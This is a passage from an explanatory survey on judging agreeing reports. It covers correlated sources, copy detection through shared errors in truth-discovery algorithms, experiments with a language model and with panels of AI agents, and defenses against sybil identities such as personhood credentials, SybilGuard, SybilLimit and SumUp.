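A real planner could write a few dissenting reports. If it perfectly imitated the mixture that independent sources would produce for a true claim, a split would no longer rule out a planner, and unanimity would be no more typical of a planner than of independent sources. The reversal would then disappear, and further agreement would raise the ratio towards a limit of 1/c.

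Unanimity is suspicious only when honest sources would be expected to disagree, so the reversal also disappears when they would all affirm a true claim. Almost everyone who watched a football match can report the final score, so nobody should be suspicious when twenty spectators give the same one. Suppose that independent sources always affirm a true claim and affirm a false one 35% of the time. With c still at 1%, one report multiplies the odds by 2.8, five by 66 and ten by 99.7.

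Unanimity also reveals little if the reader found the reports by searching for the claim, since the search may have left the dissenters out.

The calculation so far assumes that such a party is equally likely to be at work whether the claim is true or false. If these campaigns are four times as common behind false claims as behind true ones, the likelihood ratio eventually falls to about one quarter as agreeing reports accumulate, so a long unanimous run makes the claim less likely than it was before anyone reported it.

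This risk can be serious even when the correlation between sources is small. If there is a 1% chance that a single author is behind all the reports, the correlation between any two sources' errors is at most 0.02. Even at 0.02, the effective-number formula treats ten reports as 8.5 independent ones, which would multiply the odds by about 190, when the correct factor is 2.3. The correct factor is so much lower because of the rare case in which all the sources err together, whereas the formula is based on how often pairs of them do. In the simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a correlation of 0.2 made fourteen advisers unanimously wrong about 10,000 times as often as they would be if they were independent.

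### When unanimity is too good to be true

The common cause can be accidental. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same reversal for procedures that occasionally fail without anyone noticing.

Gunn and colleagues use the police line-up as an example. In an earlier experiment, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody, so in a line-up of six an innocent suspect would be chosen about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, they assumed, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt starts at even odds, its probability peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is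 biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

The rates of bias are assumptions, though Gunn and colleagues suspect that rates below 1% are too optimistic. A biased line-up also differs from a party that controls every source, because each witness still has a 10% chance of not picking the suspect. It therefore takes slightly more witnesses for unanimity to become suspicious, but the curve has the same shape.

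Once confidence starts to fall, its later course depends on what the results of the failed procedure still indicate about the truth. Another of their examples is a laboratory test that distinguishes Roman pots made in Britain from those made in Italy and is wrong 30% of the time. About 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test come out "British" 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin. Confidence that a pot is British peaks after five positive tests and then falls back towards 50%. If 80% of the pots from these workshops were British, confidence would settle at 80%. If the test still worked slightly better than chance on these pots, confidence would fall towards 50% and later rise towards certainty, because enough weakly informative results add up to strong evidence.

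Gunn and colleagues also use the model to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea. It tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and it acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to convict. Under the paper's estimates of how often judges err, and a 1% chance of a biased trial, guilt is only about 59% likely after a unanimous vote to convict, but 99% likely after a vote of 20 to 3. The exact figures mean little, because judges who confer are not independent. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence.

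In their last example, from cryptography, confidence levels off without falling. Programs check whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that a prime always passes and any other number fails at least three-quarters of the time. Sixty-four repetitions should reduce the risk of accepting a non-prime to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But there is a chance of about 1 in 4 trillion that a memory error will, over a month, change the program so that it accepts every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk, and more repetitions can't reduce it. Further passes don't lower confidence, because a prime would also pass every time.

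### Why the reports alone can't settle it

No rule can always calculate the right probability from a set of reports without information about where they came from. Bara proves this using only two reports.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports affirm it, each of which is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the claim is 70% likely to be true. If the two are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Given that they agree, the probability that the claim is true is 49/(49 + 9), or about 84.5%.

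The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. The best it can do is answer about 77%, halfway between the correct answers of 70% and 84.5%, which is about 7 percentage points off in either case. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least the gap between the two correct answers. The proof also assumes that each report's reliability is known, and a reader who had to estimate it would be worse off.

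The theorem doesn't rule out a sensible guess. If half of all such pairs are copies, a claim backed by two matching reports is true about 75% of the time, and a reader who answers 75% will be right on average. But that answer is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. It also depends on the share of copies, which anyone who benefits from fake agreement can increase. To do better, the reader needs evidence about where the reports came from. Their wording may provide some. Bara accepts that similar reports can be a sign of shared origin, but no degree of similarity settles the matter in every case.

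### Bara's experiments with a language model

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of companies, which were invented so that it could not know the answers from its training. A memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth on the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. True revenue averaged 500, and each memo's total was typically off by about 50, so even a perfect reader would get the true figure wrong.

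Two methods combined the model's estimates for each company into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive method treated the estimates as independent. The other, which Bara calls provenance-aware, used a record of which estimates came from the same memo.

In the main experiment, the model read a single memo up to 32 times for each of 300 companies. With one reading, the naive method's range contained the true revenue 94% of the time. This fell to 40% with 16 readings and 26% with 32, because the method narrowed its range as if each reading were new evidence, while its estimate hardly became more accurate. The provenance-aware method's range contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time.

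The control experiment kept the number of reports at sixteen and raised the number of separate memos behind them from one to sixteen. The gap between the methods closed steadily. When every report had its own memo, both methods' ranges contained the true revenue 93% of the time. This shows that the naive method failed because the reports shared an origin, not because there were many of them.

The provenance-aware method fell short of 95% partly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Averaging 32 readings reduced the error variance by only 18%, compared with the 65% or so expected if the reading errors had been independent. Bara estimated the correlation between two reading errors on the same memo at 0.72. Adding the error in the memo itself raises the overall correlation between reports to 0.81, so 32 readings are worth about 1.2 independent reports. When the method allowed for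 this correlation, its ranges contained the true revenue 94% to 95% of the time. Bara tried this version only after the simpler one had failed, but estimated its settings from a separate set of companies.

The last experiment tested whether a program could infer the reports' origins from their text. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four memos with independent errors. The explanations accompanying the estimates were worded either alike or differently. The program grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were, on the assumption that each group had one origin. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

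The program wrongly grouped 62% of the pairs from different memos when the wording was alike, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs from the same memo when the wording varied. Bara tried every similarity threshold that would have changed the grouping, and at each one at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because Bara replaced the model's own explanations with prepared text that did not depend on any report's contents, so the wording could not have revealed the origin. The test shows that someone who controls the wording can defeat a program that relies on it. It can't show how often ordinary copying can be detected, because ordinary copyists also carry over details, including mistakes, that the prepared text left out.

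The other results apply more narrowly because they come from one small model that was poor at arithmetic, reading artificial memos about a single kind of question. A better reader would make smaller errors, so its readings would be closer to exact copies of the memo's own figure, and repeating them would add even less. The size of the effects may therefore differ elsewhere. But the model's weakness is unlikely to explain the naive method's failure, because in the control experiment the same model produced well-calibrated ranges once each report had its own memo. Separate memos guaranteed independent errors only because Bara had generated them that way, whereas real documents with separate recorded origins can still share an unrecorded cause.

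## How can copying be inferred from shared mistakes?

Bara's proof that reports alone can't reveal their origins concerns two reports on a single question. But most sources make many claims, and comparing these can show whether one source copies another. Two bookshops that list the right author for a book may each have looked at the cover. If they also give the same wrong co-author for a second book and the same misspelt name for a third, one probably copied the other, or both copied the same list.

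Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare inferring copying from shared mistakes to the way teachers catch pupils who copy in a multiple-choice quiz. Editors of ancient and medieval texts have long used the same principle to work out how manuscripts are related. They group manuscripts by shared errors, because two manuscripts that share a correct reading may both preserve the author's words. They ignore slips that two scribes could easily make separately, such as skipping from one word to its next occurrence a line below. The test doesn't depend on similar wording, which *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) treats as separate from whether one report derives from another.

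### The probability of sharing a value

*Truth discovery* algorithms take conflicting claims from many sources and estimate both which claims are true and how reliable each source is. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, added an estimate of which sources copy from others. The input is a table of the values each source gives for each item, such as the authors a bookshop lists for a book. Each item has exactly one true value. The table doesn't show which values are true, which sources are accurate or who copies from whom.

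In the basic model, an independent source gives a false value with probability ε, and each of the n possible false values is equally likely. A copier copies each value with probability c and otherwise supplies its own.

Take two sources and one item. If the sources are independent, both give the true value with probability (1−ε)². Each gives any particular false value with probability ε/n, so they share a false value with probability n × (ε/n)², or ε²/n. If one copies from the other, they agree automatically with probability c, and otherwise behave like independent sources:

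both give the true value: c(1−ε) + (1−c)(1−ε)²

both give the same false value: cε + (1−c)ε²/n

The table shows the results for sources that are right 80% of the time, with ten possible errors and a copier that copies 80% of its values.

| What the two sources do | If independent | If one copies | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the true value | 64% | 76.8% | Copying, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Share a false value | 0.4% | 16.1% | Copying, by 40 to 1 |
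| Give different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | Independence, by 5 to 1 |

The same equations give a simpler rule. If an independent source would give a value with probability q, a match on that value multiplies the odds of copying by (1−c) + c/q. In the table, q is 0.8 for the true value and 0.02 for each false one. A shared error is strong evidence of copying because an independent source would rarely make that particular error. If half of all errors were the same popular mistake, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, q for that mistake would be 0.1 and the factor would drop from 40 to about 8.

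To judge a pair of sources, the algorithm multiplies the factors for all the items that both cover:

odds of copying = prior odds × 1.2^(shared true values) × 40^(shared false values) ÷ 5^(differences)

At these settings, one disagreement cancels about nine shared true values, but a single shared error outweighs two disagreements.

### Five sources on five researchers

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources, here called A to E, that list where five computer scientists work. Only A is right about all five scientists. D and E copied from C, and E changed one entry.

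| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

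A majority vote is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, because C's errors get three votes each. Someone who knew the right answers could easily spot the copying. At the settings above, A and B share three true values and differ on the other two, which is evidence of about 14 to 1 against copying. C and D share two true values and three false ones, which favours copying by more than 90,000 to 1.

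The algorithm isn't given the right answers, so it has to estimate truth and copying together. In the first round, it allows for each shared value being either true or false. C, D and E agree on so many values that it assigns each pair among them a 0.99 probability of being dependent. A and B, which share three values, also get a high probability, 0.87.

The algorithm then counts one source for each value in full and weights each further source by the probability that it gave the value independently of those already counted. For Halevy, C's vote for Washington counts as 1, D's as 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.21, and E's as 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04, for a total of about 1.25. The two votes for Google add up to 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87), or 1.30, so Google narrowly wins.

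The algorithm now treats Google as provisionally true and estimates copying again. A and B now appear to share only true values, so the probability that they are dependent falls to 0.18. C, D and E still share errors, so the probabilities of dependence among them stay at 0.97 or above. Google's vote rises to 1.85 in the second round, while Washington's stays at 1.25. The answers then stop changing, with four of the five correct. The answer for Carey is still wrong because A and B disagree about him, which leaves UC Irvine and AT&T with one vote each against 1.25 for BEA.

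A fuller version, ACCU, fixes this by also estimating each source's accuracy, which is the average probability that its values are true. It multiplies each discounted vote by ln[n × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)]. The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio that the source's report provides for its value over any one rival. In each round, ACCU estimates copying, then the probability of each value, then accuracy. Source A's estimated accuracy rises from 0.52 after the first round to 0.97 after the eleventh, while C's falls from 0.53 to 0.40. By the fourth round, A's vote is enough to make UC Irvine the answer for Carey.

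The algorithm must check for copying from the first round. If it began with a plain vote, C's errors would win, and C, D and E would appear to share only true values. C and D would look like the most accurate sources, and their errors would gain weight with each round.

### From TruthFinder to later methods

This is a weakness of TruthFinder, a 2007 method that introduced Bayesian analysis to truth discovery. It scores a value highly if trusted sources give it, and scores a source highly if its values seem true. It treats a value as wrong only if every source that gives it is wrong, so three sources with trust scores of 0.8 make a value 99.2% certain (1 − 0.2³), whatever values other sources give. TruthFinder includes a damping factor to reduce this overconfidence, but the factor is the same for all sources and doesn't identify copiers. In the five-source example, TruthFinder accepts every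 value that C gives.

ACCU can also infer who copied from whom. Suppose two bookshops share fifty listings, 90% of them correct. If the first shop's other listings are also about 90% correct, but only about half of the second shop's are, the second shop is probably the copier, because its shared listings are more accurate than the rest of its catalogue. In 2010, Dong and three colleagues extended the method to distinguish direct copying from copying through an intermediary, and from cases where both sources copied the same third source.

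This approach compares sources at a single moment, but facts change. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that a copier may no longer match its original if it rarely updates, while an honest source that updates slowly can look like a copier. Two sites that both stopped updating would also share many values that were once true but now count as errors. A companion method from 2009 therefore examines the history of each source's updates. Pochampally and colleagues later proposed correlation fusion, which allows for sources whose answers are correlated for reasons other than copying.

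Comparing every pair of sources on every item is slow. In *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues made this 100 to 1,000 times faster by listing which sources share each value and starting with the values that would be the strongest evidence of copying. In their example, ten sources name the capitals of American states. Two of them give the same wrong capitals for New Jersey, New York and Florida, and the program can detect that one copied the other after checking only two of these errors. Pairs that share nothing, or only a few true values, never need a full comparison.

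*Value Veracity Estimation for Multi-Truth Objects via a Graph-Based Approach* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to questions with several right answers, such as the names of a person's children. It calls shared true values "supportive agreement" and shared false ones "malicious agreement", though a shared error shows only a likely common origin, not a motive. On the book data, its method scored 0.79 on a scale that accounts for both missed authors and wrongly added ones, compared with 0.78 for the best rival and 0.72 for voting.

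### Results on books, flights and stocks

Dong and colleagues tested their algorithms on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the answers against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) later ran a similar comparison on stock prices from 55 websites and flight times from 38, which they had collected in 2011. The table shows how often each approach chose the right value.

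| Data | Majority vote | Weighting by accuracy alone | Weighting by accuracy, with copy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| Flights, one day | 86.4% | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| Flights, average over a month | 88.7% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Stocks, one day | 90.8% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Stocks, average over a month | 92.2% | 94.1% | 88.4% |

In the book data, ACCU and the majority vote disagreed about 143 titles. ACCU was right about 119 of these and the majority vote about 15. The ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most were large but not especially accurate. A vote among those ten alone got only 58% of the authors right.

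Copy detection helped most on the flight data because many of the copiers had copied bad data. Four sites that forwarded their queries to the same place were right only 53% of the time, and five others were right 71% of the time. On one day's data, TruthFinder was right 79.3% of the time, worse than a simple vote, because sites in the large copying groups made one another look accurate by agreeing. Its errors came mostly from these accuracy estimates, since its score rose to 95.7% when Li and colleagues supplied the sources' measured accuracy instead.

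On stocks, copy detection made the results worse. Most of the known copiers took their data from one company and were right 92% of the time, so their extra votes did little harm. The detector also counted small differences from the true value as errors, so sites with nearly correct figures appeared to share many mistakes, and the algorithm discounted sources that had copied nothing. When Li and colleagues gave the same method the sources' measured accuracy and a list of the known copiers, it scored about 96% on both stocks and flights, the best of any method.

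These tests have known answers for only a few items. On books, the gap between 83% for copy detection alone and 87% for ACCU is four titles. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, objected that such samples are too small to rank methods fairly. They compared twelve algorithms on real data and on artificial data for which they knew every answer, and found that none was consistently the best. Berti-Équille's 2018 survey, *Truth Discovery*, reports that most of the methods did poorly when most sources were unreliable. Nearly all of the methods assume that most sources are honest.

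### Too few shared items

Shared mistakes are useful for detecting copying only if the sources have enough items in common. The bookshops formed about 385,000 pairs, but fewer than 3,000 pairs had at least ten books in common. Among these, the most refined version of the algorithm found 508 that were probably dependent. The other 99% of pairs offered little to compare, since the average shop listed only 28 books.

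An account that someone has created for a single campaign may have made no other claims at all. The only thing it shares with its fellows is the disputed claim, and the evidence from that claim depends heavily on whether it is true. With the same settings as before, a formula in *Scaling up Copy Detection* gives these factors in favour of copying:

| Probability that the shared claim is true | Factor in favour of copying |
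|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 1% | 16 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.2 |

A reader who is unsure whether a claim is true learns almost nothing about copying from seeing two sources make it. The reader can use their agreement as evidence of copying only if already nearly certain that the claim is false.

### When the copiers are the majority

The same circularity affects sources with long records if enough of them copy. Their shared errors win the vote, so the algorithm labels those errors as true, and the copiers then seem to share no mistakes.

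In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) had thirteen AI agents, built on five underlying models, answer grade-school science questions, and added a growing bloc of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. A method that discounted agents for shared errors was right only about 46% of the time, because it had come to treat the bloc's wrong answers as correct. A method that discounted agents for agreeing unusually often, whether or not they seemed right, scored about 72%. When the added agents were on record as sharing one model, a method that used this record scored about 86%, however large the bloc was.

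Berti-Equille's own algorithm, BP-TD, uses either the record of the agents' underlying models or their raw agreement. It gives each agent in a group of k a weight of 1/k, so the group counts as about one vote. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, BP-TD was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote, 57.0% for the basic 2009 copy detector and 53.0% for ACCU. Correlation fusion was right 74.3% of the time, but its lead over BP-TD could be due to chance. On 10,000 questions, BP-TD's lead over the majority vote shrank to about three percentage points.

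The pool of agents suited this approach because its largest group was six agents built on the small model Llama 3.2. Each was right less than half the time, but the older methods treated their agreement as a sign of reliability. Dawid–Skene, a standard way to estimate crowd workers' accuracy, matched the majority answer of those six on 98.8% of the questions.

When Berti-Equille varied the pool, the gain often turned into a loss. Discounting the largest group beat a majority vote in 98% of randomly chosen pools on MMLU when that group was weaker than the other agents, but did worse than voting in 84% of pools when it was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested two ways to tell these situations apart without knowing any answers, and neither worked reliably. A few known answers helped more than any of the algorithms. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5%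 accuracy on the remaining questions.

Even perfect copy detection shows only who copied whom, not whether the original was right. Copies of a good source are still redundant, but in a simple vote they can help a correct answer beat answers from several worse sources.

### Colluders who tell the truth about everything else

Copiers usually don't try to avoid detection, but people who coordinate to deceive may. Dong and colleagues simulated falsifiers who tried to change a true value in a set of 25 other sources. One falsifier led, the rest copied from the leader, and all gave the same false value for the target.

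Even 1,000 falsifiers could not change one value when the followers copied everything from the leader, whether the leader was right about all the other items or only half of them. But four falsifiers were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied only 80% of the leader's values, filling in the rest at random. The random entries made the followers disagree with one another, and each disagreement is evidence of independence. Their many true values also made them look accurate, so the algorithm accepted the one false value they shared.

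Changing several values this way was much harder, because each extra shared error helped to expose the group. A group of the same kind of falsifiers needed more than 700 members to change five values. Copying less of the leader's data worked better for changing many values. If the leader was wrong half the time and the followers copied only half of the leader's values, fewer than 100 falsifiers could change 50 values.

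The method is therefore better at catching sources that copy whole catalogues than sources that agree on one lie. Someone promoting a fake wristband needs only one false claim to succeed and can fill each account with accurate posts about other products.

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tests a cruder attack on the book data. For each of 100 books, it adds as many as ten sybils that all name the same wrong author. With one sybil per book, TruthFinder was right about 53% of the books, and with ten it was right about 1%. ACCU fell from 53% to 6%. A plain majority vote fell from 49% to 26%, so with ten sybils it did better than both of the methods meant to improve on it. When the sybils each named a different wrong author, TruthFinder and ACCU stayed at 53%, which shows that the sybils' agreement caused the drop.

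Maguluri and colleagues ran ACCU without its copy detection, so their result shows the danger of estimating sources' accuracy from their agreement, but not whether the full 2009 algorithm would have been fooled. They also prepared the book data differently, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

A second test used a yes-or-no task in which about twenty crowd workers had labelled each item. With one sybil per item, ACCU was right 96.4% of the time. With five, it was right every time, probably because once the algorithm identifies voters who are always wrong, the right answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of theirs. With ten, it was wrong every time. It had rated the sybils as reliable and the honest workers as unreliable, even though the honest workers still outnumbered the sybils on each item.

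Maguluri and colleagues' database avoids this by ranking sources on information from outside the dispute. It favours bookshops that already have many listings in a consistent format, and crowd workers who did well on a separate qualification test. New identities have no such record, so the database's score stayed at 63% for books and 92.7% for the yes-or-no task, however many sybils joined. In these tests, the attackers could not take over an established shop or pass the qualification test. If they could, the database would treat their claims the same as those of the trusted sources.

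## What stops one party from posing as many sources?

Ranking sources by their past record gives new identities little weight, but it also shuts out honest newcomers. A patient attacker can have false identities behave well for months before using them. Another approach limits how many identities one party can have, or how much influence those identities can have together. Most research on this concerns networks with nobody in charge, where strangers' computers store files or vote.

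### Douceur's argument

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) describes a computer that can learn about other computers only from their messages. It stores copies of a file on several of them in case some are faulty or hostile. This protects the file only if the copies go to different machines. If one attacker runs all the identities offering storage, that attacker holds every copy.

A computer can rely on an agency that certifies identities, test each identity itself, or accept identities that others vouch for. Douceur proved that testing and vouching have limits.

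A computer can test directly whether identities belong to separate machines by giving each one a task that a single machine could not do many times at once, such as solving a puzzle within a minute. But the weakest honest machine must be able to pass, so an attacker with 5,000 times its resources can solve 5,000 puzzles and present 5,000 identities. The computer must also test everyone at the same moment, or even a weak attacker can present any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the computer can keep checking that each identity still holds the data it received, but they tie up most of the space that the network needs for its real work.

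If the computer accepts anyone for whom ten accepted identities vouch, an attacker who gets ten false identities through the test can have them vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with resources for only one identity can exploit this rule if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, this attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten. Each group vouches for the identity it tested, and the computer accepts 100 identities.

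Douceur concluded that without a central authority, false identities are always possible unless three conditions hold. Participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same time, and the number vouching for an identity must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large network. Some systems that seem to lack a central authority depend on one. For example, a program that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that hand out the addresses.

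The proof doesn't show that false identities are cheap. If each one costs a dollar and earns its owner ten cents, few people will make them.

### Certificates, fees and puzzles

In principle, an authority can stop one party from posing as many by checking documents and issuing each person one credential. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of 90 papers on the subject either proposed certification or offered no solution. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) notes that an authority trusted worldwide is hard to find, that the whole system depends on that authority, and that requests for identity documents or payment may scare many users away.

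Account fees can deter honest reviewers more than people who post fake reviews. A fee of one dollar per account would barely deter a manufacturer who wants 500 good reviews, since $500 is a small advertising budget. But it would put off many customers who have a single honest review to post and gain nothing from posting it.

Attackers can get around puzzles that only humans are supposed to solve. In *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011), Yu found that people would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text tests on sign-up pages, for a few dollars. Attackers can also copy the tests onto their own websites and let visitors solve them. Limiting each internet address to one account blocks honest people who share a connection, but not an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers.

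### Personhood credentials in 2026

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person who hasn't already registered there, without revealing who they are. The best-known issuer is World, which scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. In April 2026 it reported nearly 18 million verified people in 160 countries, though Proof of Talk notes that the figure is unaudited. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that accepted reports only from them would exclude almost everyone.

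World is trying to become more widely useful. Tinder users can display a "verified human" badge, and Zoom and Docusign have agreed to add checks. In October, World opened its app for download in more than 150 countries, although proof of personhood still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The same month, it launched tools for banks and for checking AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). Humanity Protocol, a palm-scanning imitator, switched in February from proof of personhood to credentials that prove facts such as age or residency, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*.

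A scan shows that a new person stood in front of the device, but not who controls the credential afterwards. DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game the scanning stations. World also lets verified people delegate their credentials to AI agents, so a verified person's account may still publish what a program writes. These credentials also still require an authority. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) relies on trusted issuers to attest that each person is unique.

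To protect privacy, personhood credentials are usually required to keep anyone from linking a credential's use on one service to its use on another, as DIF's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* describes. A forum can use these credentials to stop one person from opening ten accounts there, but a reader who finds ten verified accounts on ten forums can't tell whether they belong to ten people or one. Even if they belong to ten people, those people may all have read the same article or taken money from the same company.

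### Links of trust

False identities are easy to create, but an honest person's trust is harder to get. SybilGuard uses this difference by treating the identities in a system as a network, with a link between any two people who know and trust each other offline, such as colleagues or relatives. To create a link, the two agree on a shared password by phone or in person.

An attacker can make a million false identities and link them to one another freely, but each link to an honest person requires fooling that person. Links between honest people and false identities are called *attack edges*. Fooling one person creates one attack edge, no matter how many false identities the attacker has made.

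The map therefore has an honest region and a false region with few links between them, and someone who wanders at random from friend to friend will seldom cross. Suppose there are n honest people with d links each, and g attack edges. At each step there are n × d ways to leave an honest person, and g of them lead to the false region. The chance of crossing at any one step is g ÷ (n × d), which is at most g ÷ n. Over a walk of w steps, it is at most:

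g × w ÷ n

This bound also holds when people have different numbers of links, if the honest people are all connected and the walk starts from a randomly chosen honest person. With a million honest people, 100 attack edges and walks of 20 steps, at most 0.2% of walks cross an attack edge. The number of false identities doesn't appear in the formula, so making more of them doesn't help the attacker.

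In SybilGuard, Alice accepts a stranger if enough of her walks through the social network meet the stranger's walks. Each person decides in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by, so two walks that follow the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. All the walks that enter the honest region through one attack edge (a link between an honest person and a false identity) therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. If each walk is w steps long, there are at most w possibilities. SybilGuard admits one identity for each, so with g attack edges Alice accepts at most g × w false identities.

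Honest people's walks must be long enough to meet, which takes about 2,000 steps in a network of a million. Each attack edge can therefore admit about 2,000 false identities. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced this number to about ten by replacing the long walks with many short ones. Alice now accepts a stranger if one of her walks ends on the same link as one of the stranger's. Such matches are common among honest people. If two people each draw 6,000 links at random from ten million, the chance that they share at least one is about 97%.

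A few of Alice's walks still end in the false region, where the attacker can fake a match, so SybilLimit limits how many strangers each of her final links can admit. The table shows roughly how many false identities each method accepts in a network of a million honest people.

| Attack edges | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | No limit | 200,000 |

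An attacker needs about 500 attack edges to match the number of honest people under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

For voting, even ten identities per attack edge may be too many. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a system that limits each attack edge to about one bogus vote. Each vote must travel along links of trust to a trusted collector, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes. Links near the collector can carry more because honest votes converge there, while links farther away can carry one each. A distant attack edge can therefore deliver only one bogus vote, however many identities lie behind it. If the collector later marks a vote as bogus, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried it.

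In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr users, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes. Tran and colleagues also applied it to voting records from Digg, a news site where users voted on stories, and it flagged hundreds of articles that Digg had marked "popular". After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of sybil attacks.

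SumUp works less well if the attacker gets close to the collector. It also gives popular users a reason to cheat, because someone with fifty honest friends can create false identities and cast up to fifty votes instead of one.

### Why someone has to be trusted first

SybilGuard and SybilLimit start from a user who knows she is honest, and SumUp starts from a trusted collector. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that a reputation rule can't be sybil-proof if it treats all identities alike, scoring each person only by the pattern of links. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, in which such a rule fails even if an attacker may add only one identity.

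An attacker with unlimited identities can build an exact replica of the whole network out of false ones. The pattern of links is the same in both halves, so the attacker's replica of the most trusted person gets the same score as the original.

In its basic form, PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is this kind of rule. It scores a page by how often a surfer who clicks links at random would visit it. Starting the surfer from a few trusted pages, and sending them back there at intervals, helps only partly. If fake pages link only to one another, a surfer who reaches one can't leave the group until they are sent back to a trusted page. If the chance of being sent back is 15% at each step, each entry leads to about seven visits to the attacker's pages on average.

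A better method measures how much trust can flow to a person from a trusted starting point, since false identities can't increase that amount. The attacker can still rise in the ranking by refusing to pass trust on, which lowers the scores of people who depended on the attacker for it. PathRank, which ranks people by their shortest path of trust from the starting point, prevents both tactics. Anyone whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker, so cutting them off doesn't improve the attacker's rank.

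### Slow mixing and real friends

SybilGuard and SybilLimit assume that the honest region has no bottlenecks of its own. A network without bottlenecks *mixes* quickly, meaning that after a few steps a random walk's position hardly depends on where it started. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps on data from two social networks and a database of computer-science papers. Other researchers measured much slower mixing, sometimes on the same data.

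Yu traced much of the disagreement to whether researchers had first removed people with few links. The SybilLimit experiments dropped everyone with fewer than five links, which in some networks removes more than half the people. Yu replies that a real system could ask users to find five trusted contacts. Those with fewer could adopt a friend's judgements about whom to trust, but most others would not accept them, so their votes would not count, which is a serious drawback if the system is meant to hear from everyone.

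The problem isn't limited to people with few friends, because honest people form communities with many links inside them and few between them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues show in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* that an attacker with a few well-placed links to Alice's community can make the false identities look like another such community. Alice must then either reject honest people outside her own community or accept the false identities along with them.

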